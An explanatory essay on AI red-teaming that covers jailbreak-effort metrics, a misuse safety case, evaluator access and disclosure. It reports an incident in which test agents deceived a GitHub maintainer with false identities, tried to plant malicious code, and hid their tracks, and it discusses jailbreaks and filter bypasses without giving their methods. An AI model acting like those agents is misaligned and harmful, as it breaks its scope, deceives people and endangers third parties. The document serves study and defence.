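Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating for secrecy could change even faster, since a confidential method becomes public as soon as someone leaks it, and Anthropic would then have to rescore the jailbreak.

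### Effort in hours and dollars

A simpler approach is to report how much effort a bypass took. The time AISI took rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, roughly 40-fold, which the UK government presented as progress "between model generations". But the comparison involves only two systems, and other AISI results differ almost as much for a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's red-team lead, one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms.

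AISI's report finds large differences between developers too. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to break others. Models with downloadable weights were quick to break, since anyone can remove their safeguards. General ability is a poor guide to robustness, so a developer can't assume its next model will be harder to break just because it is more intelligent.

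More recent figures include prices as well as hours. The dollar amounts come from FAR.AI's ranking, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and the GPT-5.5 result comes from AISI.

| Model tested in 2026 | Subject | Effort for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 | Its weakest subject | $24 |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Under $300 each |
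| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Chemical, biological or cyber attacks | None found below an estimated $14,000 |

The last row is a lower limit on the price, and only for the kinds of attack that FAR.AI tried. The cheap results are more certain, because an attack that worked for $24 shows that an attacker could succeed for that amount.

#### What Anthropic's figures can support

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted a method as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

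| Version | Queries | High-risk methods found | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| New classifier, one stage | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| New classifiers, two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single find. If it had been no stronger than the two-stage version, 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 finds on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the previous generation's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. These calculations treat the queries as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is greater. The versions also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards along the way. The figures suggest an improvement but don't show how large it was.

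Average discovery times also make the task look easier than it was for a typical participant, because they count only those who succeeded. The person who found the one high-risk method in the production version took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The total is more relevant to someone deciding whether to start an attack, though neither figure matters to someone who can buy the finished method.

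Results also depend on what counts as a bypass. Anthropic said outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A method that unlocks only a few answers isn't universal, so it would not contradict the programme's result.

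Automation makes human hours a less useful measure of the effort an attack takes. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If attackers obtain such tools, the hours a human expert once needed will overstate the effort required.

Developers can also report how often a model refuses a fixed set of attacks. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against attacks that OpenAI already had, but the refusal rate doesn't measure how long someone would need to devise a new attack.

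### How a safety case turns effort into risk

Seven hours might deter a bored teenager and hardly delay someone planning a mass poisoning. To decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a developer has to connect the effort with the people who might make it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and novices, whom they define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument proceeds as follows:

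1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the number of successful requests against the time spent evading the safeguards.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost. The testers keep their accounts during the main test, and a separate team measures how hard it is to return after a ban.
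4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the time a novice would need to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. Experts estimate how many novices will make an attempt, how long they will persist and how their chance of success grows with time.
6. The developer uses these estimates to calculate the expected harm with and without the assistant.

The red-team result enters the calculation as a delay. Suppose that a novice with an unprotected assistant makes Q useful requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same point E(r) days later:

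p_safe(r/Q + E(r)) = p_open(r/Q)

Here p_open is the chance of success with the unprotected assistant after a given time, and p_safe is the chance with the protected one. The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

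As an invented example, suppose a project needs 100 requests at five a day, so it takes 20 days. Ten novices start each year, half of them would persist for 20 days, and each one who finishes has a 10% chance of success. An unprotected assistant would then lead to 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 successes a year. If evading a protected assistant's safeguards takes another 40 days and only one novice in ten would persist for 60, the figure falls to 0.1. If novices without any AI would succeed 0.05 times a year, the unprotected assistant would add 0.45 successes a year and the protected one would add 0.05.

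#### The response to a leak

The safeguards lose most of this benefit if someone posts a universal jailbreak. In the example, evasion might then take one day instead of 40, and nearly half of the novices would persist to the end. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release. Their hypothetical developer pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed an agreed threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

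Clymer and colleagues chose one month for repairs arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because each novice still needed weeks or months to finish. The developer would therefore have about two months to notice the problem and one month to fix it. The plan would fail for any harm that a user could cause within a few days of getting the jailbreak, which they leave as an open problem.

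#### The assumptions that matter most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk model:

- Novices need at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards.
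- They make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

They acknowledge that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. If the values are too cautious, the model may raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The number of added successes probably depends most on the estimate of how long novices will persist. That estimate comes from surveying experts, so more hours of testing can't correct a mistake in it. In the invented example, if three novices in ten would persist for 60 days, instead of the one in ten first estimated, the protected assistant would add 0.25 successes a year. That is five times as many as before, although the red team's result hasn't changed.

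The assumption that only time matters is also doubtful, because an attacker can spend money to save time. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for the two strongest models, but the novices in the safety case may have up to $30,000. Someone the safety case is meant to cover could therefore still jailbreak a model that passed FAR.AI's test.

The red team has to be a cautious stand-in for these novices, so Clymer and colleagues turn most of the premises about ability, knowledge, patience and methods into requirements. The developer hires testers with a record of evading safeguards, gives them at least as much information as a novice would have and pays them well for success. Testers cannot own shares in the company, because that could give them a reason to fail. After release, testers can spend months searching for ways around the safeguards, and can look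 online for methods that other people have found. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the product, apart from differences that would not help a novice.

These requirements make a failed test much more informative, but they apply to novices acting alone. The developer must argue separately that the assistant would not add serious risk by helping experts or organised groups. The developer also has to learn about new jailbreaks in time. The month for repairs begins only when the developer identifies the rising risk, and an attacker who has found a jailbreak has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

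## Rules of engagement, disclosure and repair

A red team's rules of engagement are the written limits on what it may touch, do, keep and publish. Without them, much of its work would be illegal. Unlike a criminal, a red team that finds a way into a bank or past a chatbot's safeguards has agreed beforehand not to keep it secret, use it or sell it.

### What the rules contain

In a European bank test, most of the rules appear in the red team's plan. The plan lists the systems the testers may attack and the methods they may use. It sets ethical limits on deceiving staff and sets out how the testers will protect any personal data they find. It also includes instructions for reaching the control team, which can suspend the test if an attack threatens to do real damage. EU law requires the testers to carry professional indemnity insurance in case an attack causes such damage.

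Whoever gives permission for a test must have the right to give it. In September 2019, deputies arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired their company to test the building, but the county sheriff said the state had no authority over county property. Prosecutors dropped the charges about four months later.

The boundary of a red-team test is harder to draw for an AI agent. The agent may send email, edit shared documents or visit websites, and its developer can't give permission on behalf of everyone it might reach.

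AI testers also need rules for handling the output they obtain. A bank's testers can copy one customer record to prove they reached a database, and then delete it. But a tester who gets a model to write usable instructions for a weapon has created what the safeguard was meant to prevent. The rules therefore have to cover who may read such an answer, where the testers may store it and when they must destroy it.

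Organisations that hold this kind of material are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

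### Why bank tests are secret

Keeping the test secret from the blue team lets the bank learn how well it is defended in an ordinary week, because a blue team that knows an attack is coming will watch its screens more closely.

A small control team inside the bank still has to know about the test. Suppose the blue team spots an intruder and decides to disconnect the payment system. The control team has to find out from the testers whether the intruder is one of them and, if so, prevent the shutdown without revealing the test. It also has to notice if the intruder is a real criminal. Its members need enough seniority to overrule other staff, but there must be few of them, because each extra person might accidentally reveal the test.

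The authority is involved because the bank has a conflict of interest. The bank pays for the test and would prefer a flattering result, which it could get by choosing an unimportant system or warning the defenders. After the test, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly, which authorities in other EU countries can accept instead of ordering another test. A bank with serious weaknesses can still receive an attestation, because it covers how the test was conducted.

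A red team's report on a bank stays confidential because it describes working ways to break in. Customers rely on the supervisor to read it and insist on repairs. Most AI developers have no supervisor with comparable powers, so the public depends much more on what outside testers are free to publish.

### What an AI developer can see

A developer usually knows about an outside test of an unreleased model because it has to supply the model. The model also tends to run on the developer's computers, so every prompt and reply passes through them. If the developer kept the prompts, it could train its next model on them, and that model might score better without being any safer against other attacks.

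The EU Code of Practice addresses this risk by committing its signatories not to store and analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar protection, "zero-data retention", but says the company provided it only "where needed". Some evaluators may be happy to share their records once a test is over, since a developer needs examples of a failure in order to repair it.

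Keeping a test secret from an AI developer matters less than keeping one secret from a bank's defenders, at least when the aim is to find out what a model can do. The closest thing to a blue team at an AI company is the staff who watch for misuse and close accounts. To test them the way a bank tests its defenders, a few managers could let testers open ordinary accounts and tell nobody else. This would work for a product already on sale, but not for an unreleased model that only a few approved people can use.

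The larger difference is that an authority can order a bank to undergo a test, while outside testing of AI models has mostly depended on the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

### Evaluators inside the companies

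Until recently, developers also had considerable control over what testers published. In November 2025 OpenAI said that its outside assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and that it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Under its contracts, the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. Several critical organisations published reports under these terms, and OpenAI said that payment never depended on the result. But if a report contained no serious criticism, readers couldn't tell whether the assessor had none to make or OpenAI had not approved its publication.

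The arrangement came under pressure in 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that both companies were still seeking editorial restrictions in October. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

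#### METR at Anthropic

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access on 15 October, it argued that outsiders should see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions, because Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious people or competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

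Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports but can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian account of the announcement (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, but may not reveal what was removed. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, as EconoTimes points out.

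METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had excellent access, but for this project Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the October announcement described. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

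METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is more useful than a report that omits evidence without saying so. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't judge whether they would have chosen the same one, so they have to trust METR, much as bank customers trust a supervisor.

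#### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Each has its own subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

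Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access during the review. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report its requests and any that OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the participating staff and pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

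The terms for Apollo Research, quoted by Mowshowitz, include an unusual rule that Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistaken remark as fact, and staff may talk more freely if nobody will quote them. It also gives OpenAI some control over the publication of findings that only its employees know about. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

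| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can have removed | Information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
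| Another limit | Anthropic decides what fits the categories | Facts from staff need confirmation or independent proof | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about cuts | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions in a meaningful way |

Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model. If they find a problem in it, the public will not hear about it, although the board's committee will. This last limit on Transluce is serious because the case for putting evaluators inside a company rests largely on risks that arise before release.

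Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Sam Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

#### The comparison with bank examiners

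Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison when the company first made it in September, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

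Gyges is right that METR lacks authority: it can describe a danger but can't order Anthropic to act on it. The conclusion that METR is no meaningful check at all is too strong, though, because a company that has publicly given up its veto would face criticism if it ended the arrangement after a bad report. That pressure works only while people are watching. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A legal right of access would answer much of the objection.

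### When the system under test leaves the scope

Rules of engagement normally bind the testers. A conventional target, such as a bank's payment server, doesn't need rules of its own because it won't respond to a test by attacking a third party. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing did something close to attacking a third party.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. To see what a capable attacker could achieve, AISI followed common practice by giving the agents open internet access and disabling the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

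On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had been going on since 25 July.

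The agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious programs.

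Another agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found these messages and used them.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. The division by model follows from its figures:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
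| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The model went out of bounds in about a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs, but that fraction is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. A single agent took most of the out-of-bounds actions in one sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because some agents used what others had left behind.

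#### What the agents had been told

AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge and had given them internet access to download tools. It had not specifically told them to leave other people's systems alone or to avoid deceiving anyone. Earlier experience had not made it clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But the mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

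AISI also can't yet say when the agents knew that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed it was all part of a fictional test. A model that has learned to recognise tests might treat a real maintainer as part of the simulation. That would make its behaviour less sinister, but just as dangerous for the maintainer.

#### What changed afterwards

AISI is making three main changes. It is building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify internet access each time they grant it, rather than granting it by default. It is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, because the July alert came from general security monitoring after the fact. It is also checking more carefully that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. In addition to these changes, AISI is auditing past tests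 for similar behaviour and plans an independent review by METR.

AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. Conventional security analysts already study computer viruses on isolated machines, because a live virus may spread to the computers of people who never agreed to the experiment. They can still observe most of what an ordinary virus does when it is cut off from the internet, but an agent without internet access is a weaker attacker than the one AISI wanted to measure. Tighter containment therefore makes the test less realistic, and the designers have to decide how much realism to give up.

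AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases no technical barrier was in place and an alert person prevented it. METR said in August that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### From a finding to a repair

When a red team reports a software flaw, engineers reproduce it, find the cause and change the code, sometimes with as little as one line that checks the length of an input. They then repeat the attack, which should fail every time, and they can usually explain why it does. Getting everyone to install the update is often the hard part.

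Suppose a red team gets a chatbot to give dangerous advice by disguising the request as part of a story. Blocking that exact prompt would achieve almost nothing, because the tester could change the story. The finding is one example of a class of failures that nobody can fully define. The developer can repair the problem in three main ways, two of which only reduce the number of failures.

- **Retraining:** the developer trains the model on many similar requests until it refuses most of them. Other disguises may still work, and the model may start refusing innocent fiction.
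- **Filtering:** the developer adds or adjusts a filter that blocks suspicious requests or answers. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless ones.
- **Restricting the system:** the developer removes a tool or a permission, so that a misled model can't do the damage. This can close a route completely, but the product becomes less useful.

A made-up example shows why developers don't simply make the filter stricter. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it lets five dangerous ones through and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting might block 99% of dangerous requests and 1% of harmless ones, which would let one dangerous request through and block about 10,000 harmless ones. The stricter filter would therefore stop four more dangerous requests but block about 9,000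 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the filter is meant to stop help with a weapon, but it clearly isn't if the filter is meant to stop mild profanity.

Restricting what the system can do is the option closest to an ordinary patch. If an assistant leaks files because it follows instructions hidden in an email, the developer may never manage to train it to ignore every such instruction, but can require a person to approve any attachment it sends outside the company. The model is still as easy to manipulate, but this attack no longer works unless the attacker also fools the approver. Restricting the system doesn't help when the model gives dangerous advice, because the harm is in the answer itself.

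#### Checking the repair

Testers can confirm many software fixes by repeating the original attack, but a model that resists the same attack after repair may still fail on variations of it. They therefore need to test the model on many variations that the developer did not use for retraining. Even if it handles 300 of them without a failure, its failure rate could still be about 1%.

A check can also be missing, as when AISI couldn't test OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. A bank's repair plan doesn't guarantee a good repair either, but the bank sends the plan to an authority with legal powers, so that authority knows what the bank promised.

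Models with downloadable weights are the hardest to repair, because the developer can't recall the copies people already have. Old software also stays in use, usually because its owners neglect to update it, even though updating would benefit them. But someone who wants to use a model for harm has good reason to keep the version without the fix.

#### Spectre and internet routing

Some conventional flaws are just as hard to fix. Researchers disclosed one, Spectre, in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain that may let another program infer secret data. Nearly all fast processors used this technique, and nobody could replace them all. Software changes blocked particular attacks but often slowed computers somewhat, and researchers kept finding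 new variants for years.

An even older problem is that internet routing grew up on the assumption that networks accurately announce which addresses they can reach. In 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally drew much of the world's YouTube traffic to itself, which made the site unreachable for about two hours. Signed records now let a network check who is entitled to announce an address, but they help only where networks use them, and they don't verify the rest of the route.

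Conventional systems can also have weaknesses that are shared by a whole class of systems, are hard to fix completely and persist after the first repair. For example, training a bank employee who fell for a deceptive phone call makes another mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out. Organisations live with such flaws by reducing the damage, which is also sensible for anyone deploying a chatbot.

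Flaws like Spectre still differ from those in language models in two ways. In conventional software they are exceptions, and engineers fix thousands of other flaws outright, whereas developers of language models usually repair flaws only partially. Engineers also understand how Spectre works, so they can state which designs are vulnerable. When a story gets past a language model's safeguards, the developer often can't say which other stories would work.

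### Reporting a flaw without an invitation

A hired red team reports to its client, but a customer or independent researcher who comes across a flaw has to find out whom to tell and may be sued by the company. The usual practice in security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix the flaw and gives them time before making it public. AISI did something similar after the July incident. Before publishing its report, it notified GitHub, helped to remove what the agents had left there and contacted others who were affected.

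In a survey of 264 AI vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. Even where a channel exists, it may not cover the flaw a researcher has found.

OpenAI, for example, encourages good-faith research and pays for reports of security flaws. It can also list flaws in its own products in the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each flaw a number security teams can refer to. Its policy on these numbers (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. That clearly includes a bug that exposes another customer's conversations, but a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice may compromise none of the three. The standard definition of a security flaw therefore leaves out one of the main things that AI red teams look for.

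AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how to extend security's approach to these cases through a safeguard bypass programme, in which a company invites people to report ways around a model's safeguards and may pay for the reports. Such a programme is harder to run than one for software bugs. The company has to define what counts as a bypass, or it will receive too many reports of trivial failures, such as rude answers. It also needs a way to reproduce a failure that may appear only once in 50 tries, and to decide whether two prompts that look different exploit the same weakness.

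#### Legal protection for testers

A contract protects hired testers, as long as it was signed by someone with the authority to approve the test. Uninvited researchers have less protection. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, however, and because the policy was written to cover research into security flaws, it may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

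For many AI researchers, losing an account is a more immediate worry than legal action. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, and its monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal, because both send the same prompts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith research or suspend accounts for it.

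The second promise, not to ban researchers, is difficult to keep safely. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to avoid a ban, criminals would claim it too. A company could register researchers in advance, but then it would be choosing its own critics. Having an independent body approve them would reduce this conflict of interest but cause some delay. Researchers would still have to respect limits, such as collecting no more dangerous answers than they need to demonstrate a weakness.

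### The case against publishing everything

Security researchers have long argued for eventually publishing the flaws they find. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline pressures slow vendors, and publication lets customers protect themselves and other engineers learn from the mistake.

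Those benefits depend partly on whether a fix exists. A published software flaw becomes less dangerous as people install the update. A universal jailbreak may have no complete repair after 90 days, and anyone who can copy text can use it. If the method also works on models with downloadable weights, copies people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable however long the researcher waits to publish.

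Secrecy also has drawbacks. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models, and they can't defend against a method they don't know about. Criminals may find the method independently. A developer that knows nobody will publish the findings has less reason to fix the problem quickly, and can tell the public that its safeguards are strong while holding unpublished reports that show they are weak.

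Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by publishing an attack's results and sharing its method privately with the developer and with others whose models may have the same weakness. The published results can include which model failed, for what kind of request, how long the attack took, when the researchers told the developer and whether the repair held up. Customers and governments need this information to judge a model, but hardly any of them need the method.

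Under this compromise, someone must still decide who receives the method. Sharing it with ten companies is safer than posting it online, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Outsiders must also take the researchers' word for the result, because they cannot repeat the experiment without the method. A second team with access to the method could repeat the experiment and publish whether it got the same result.
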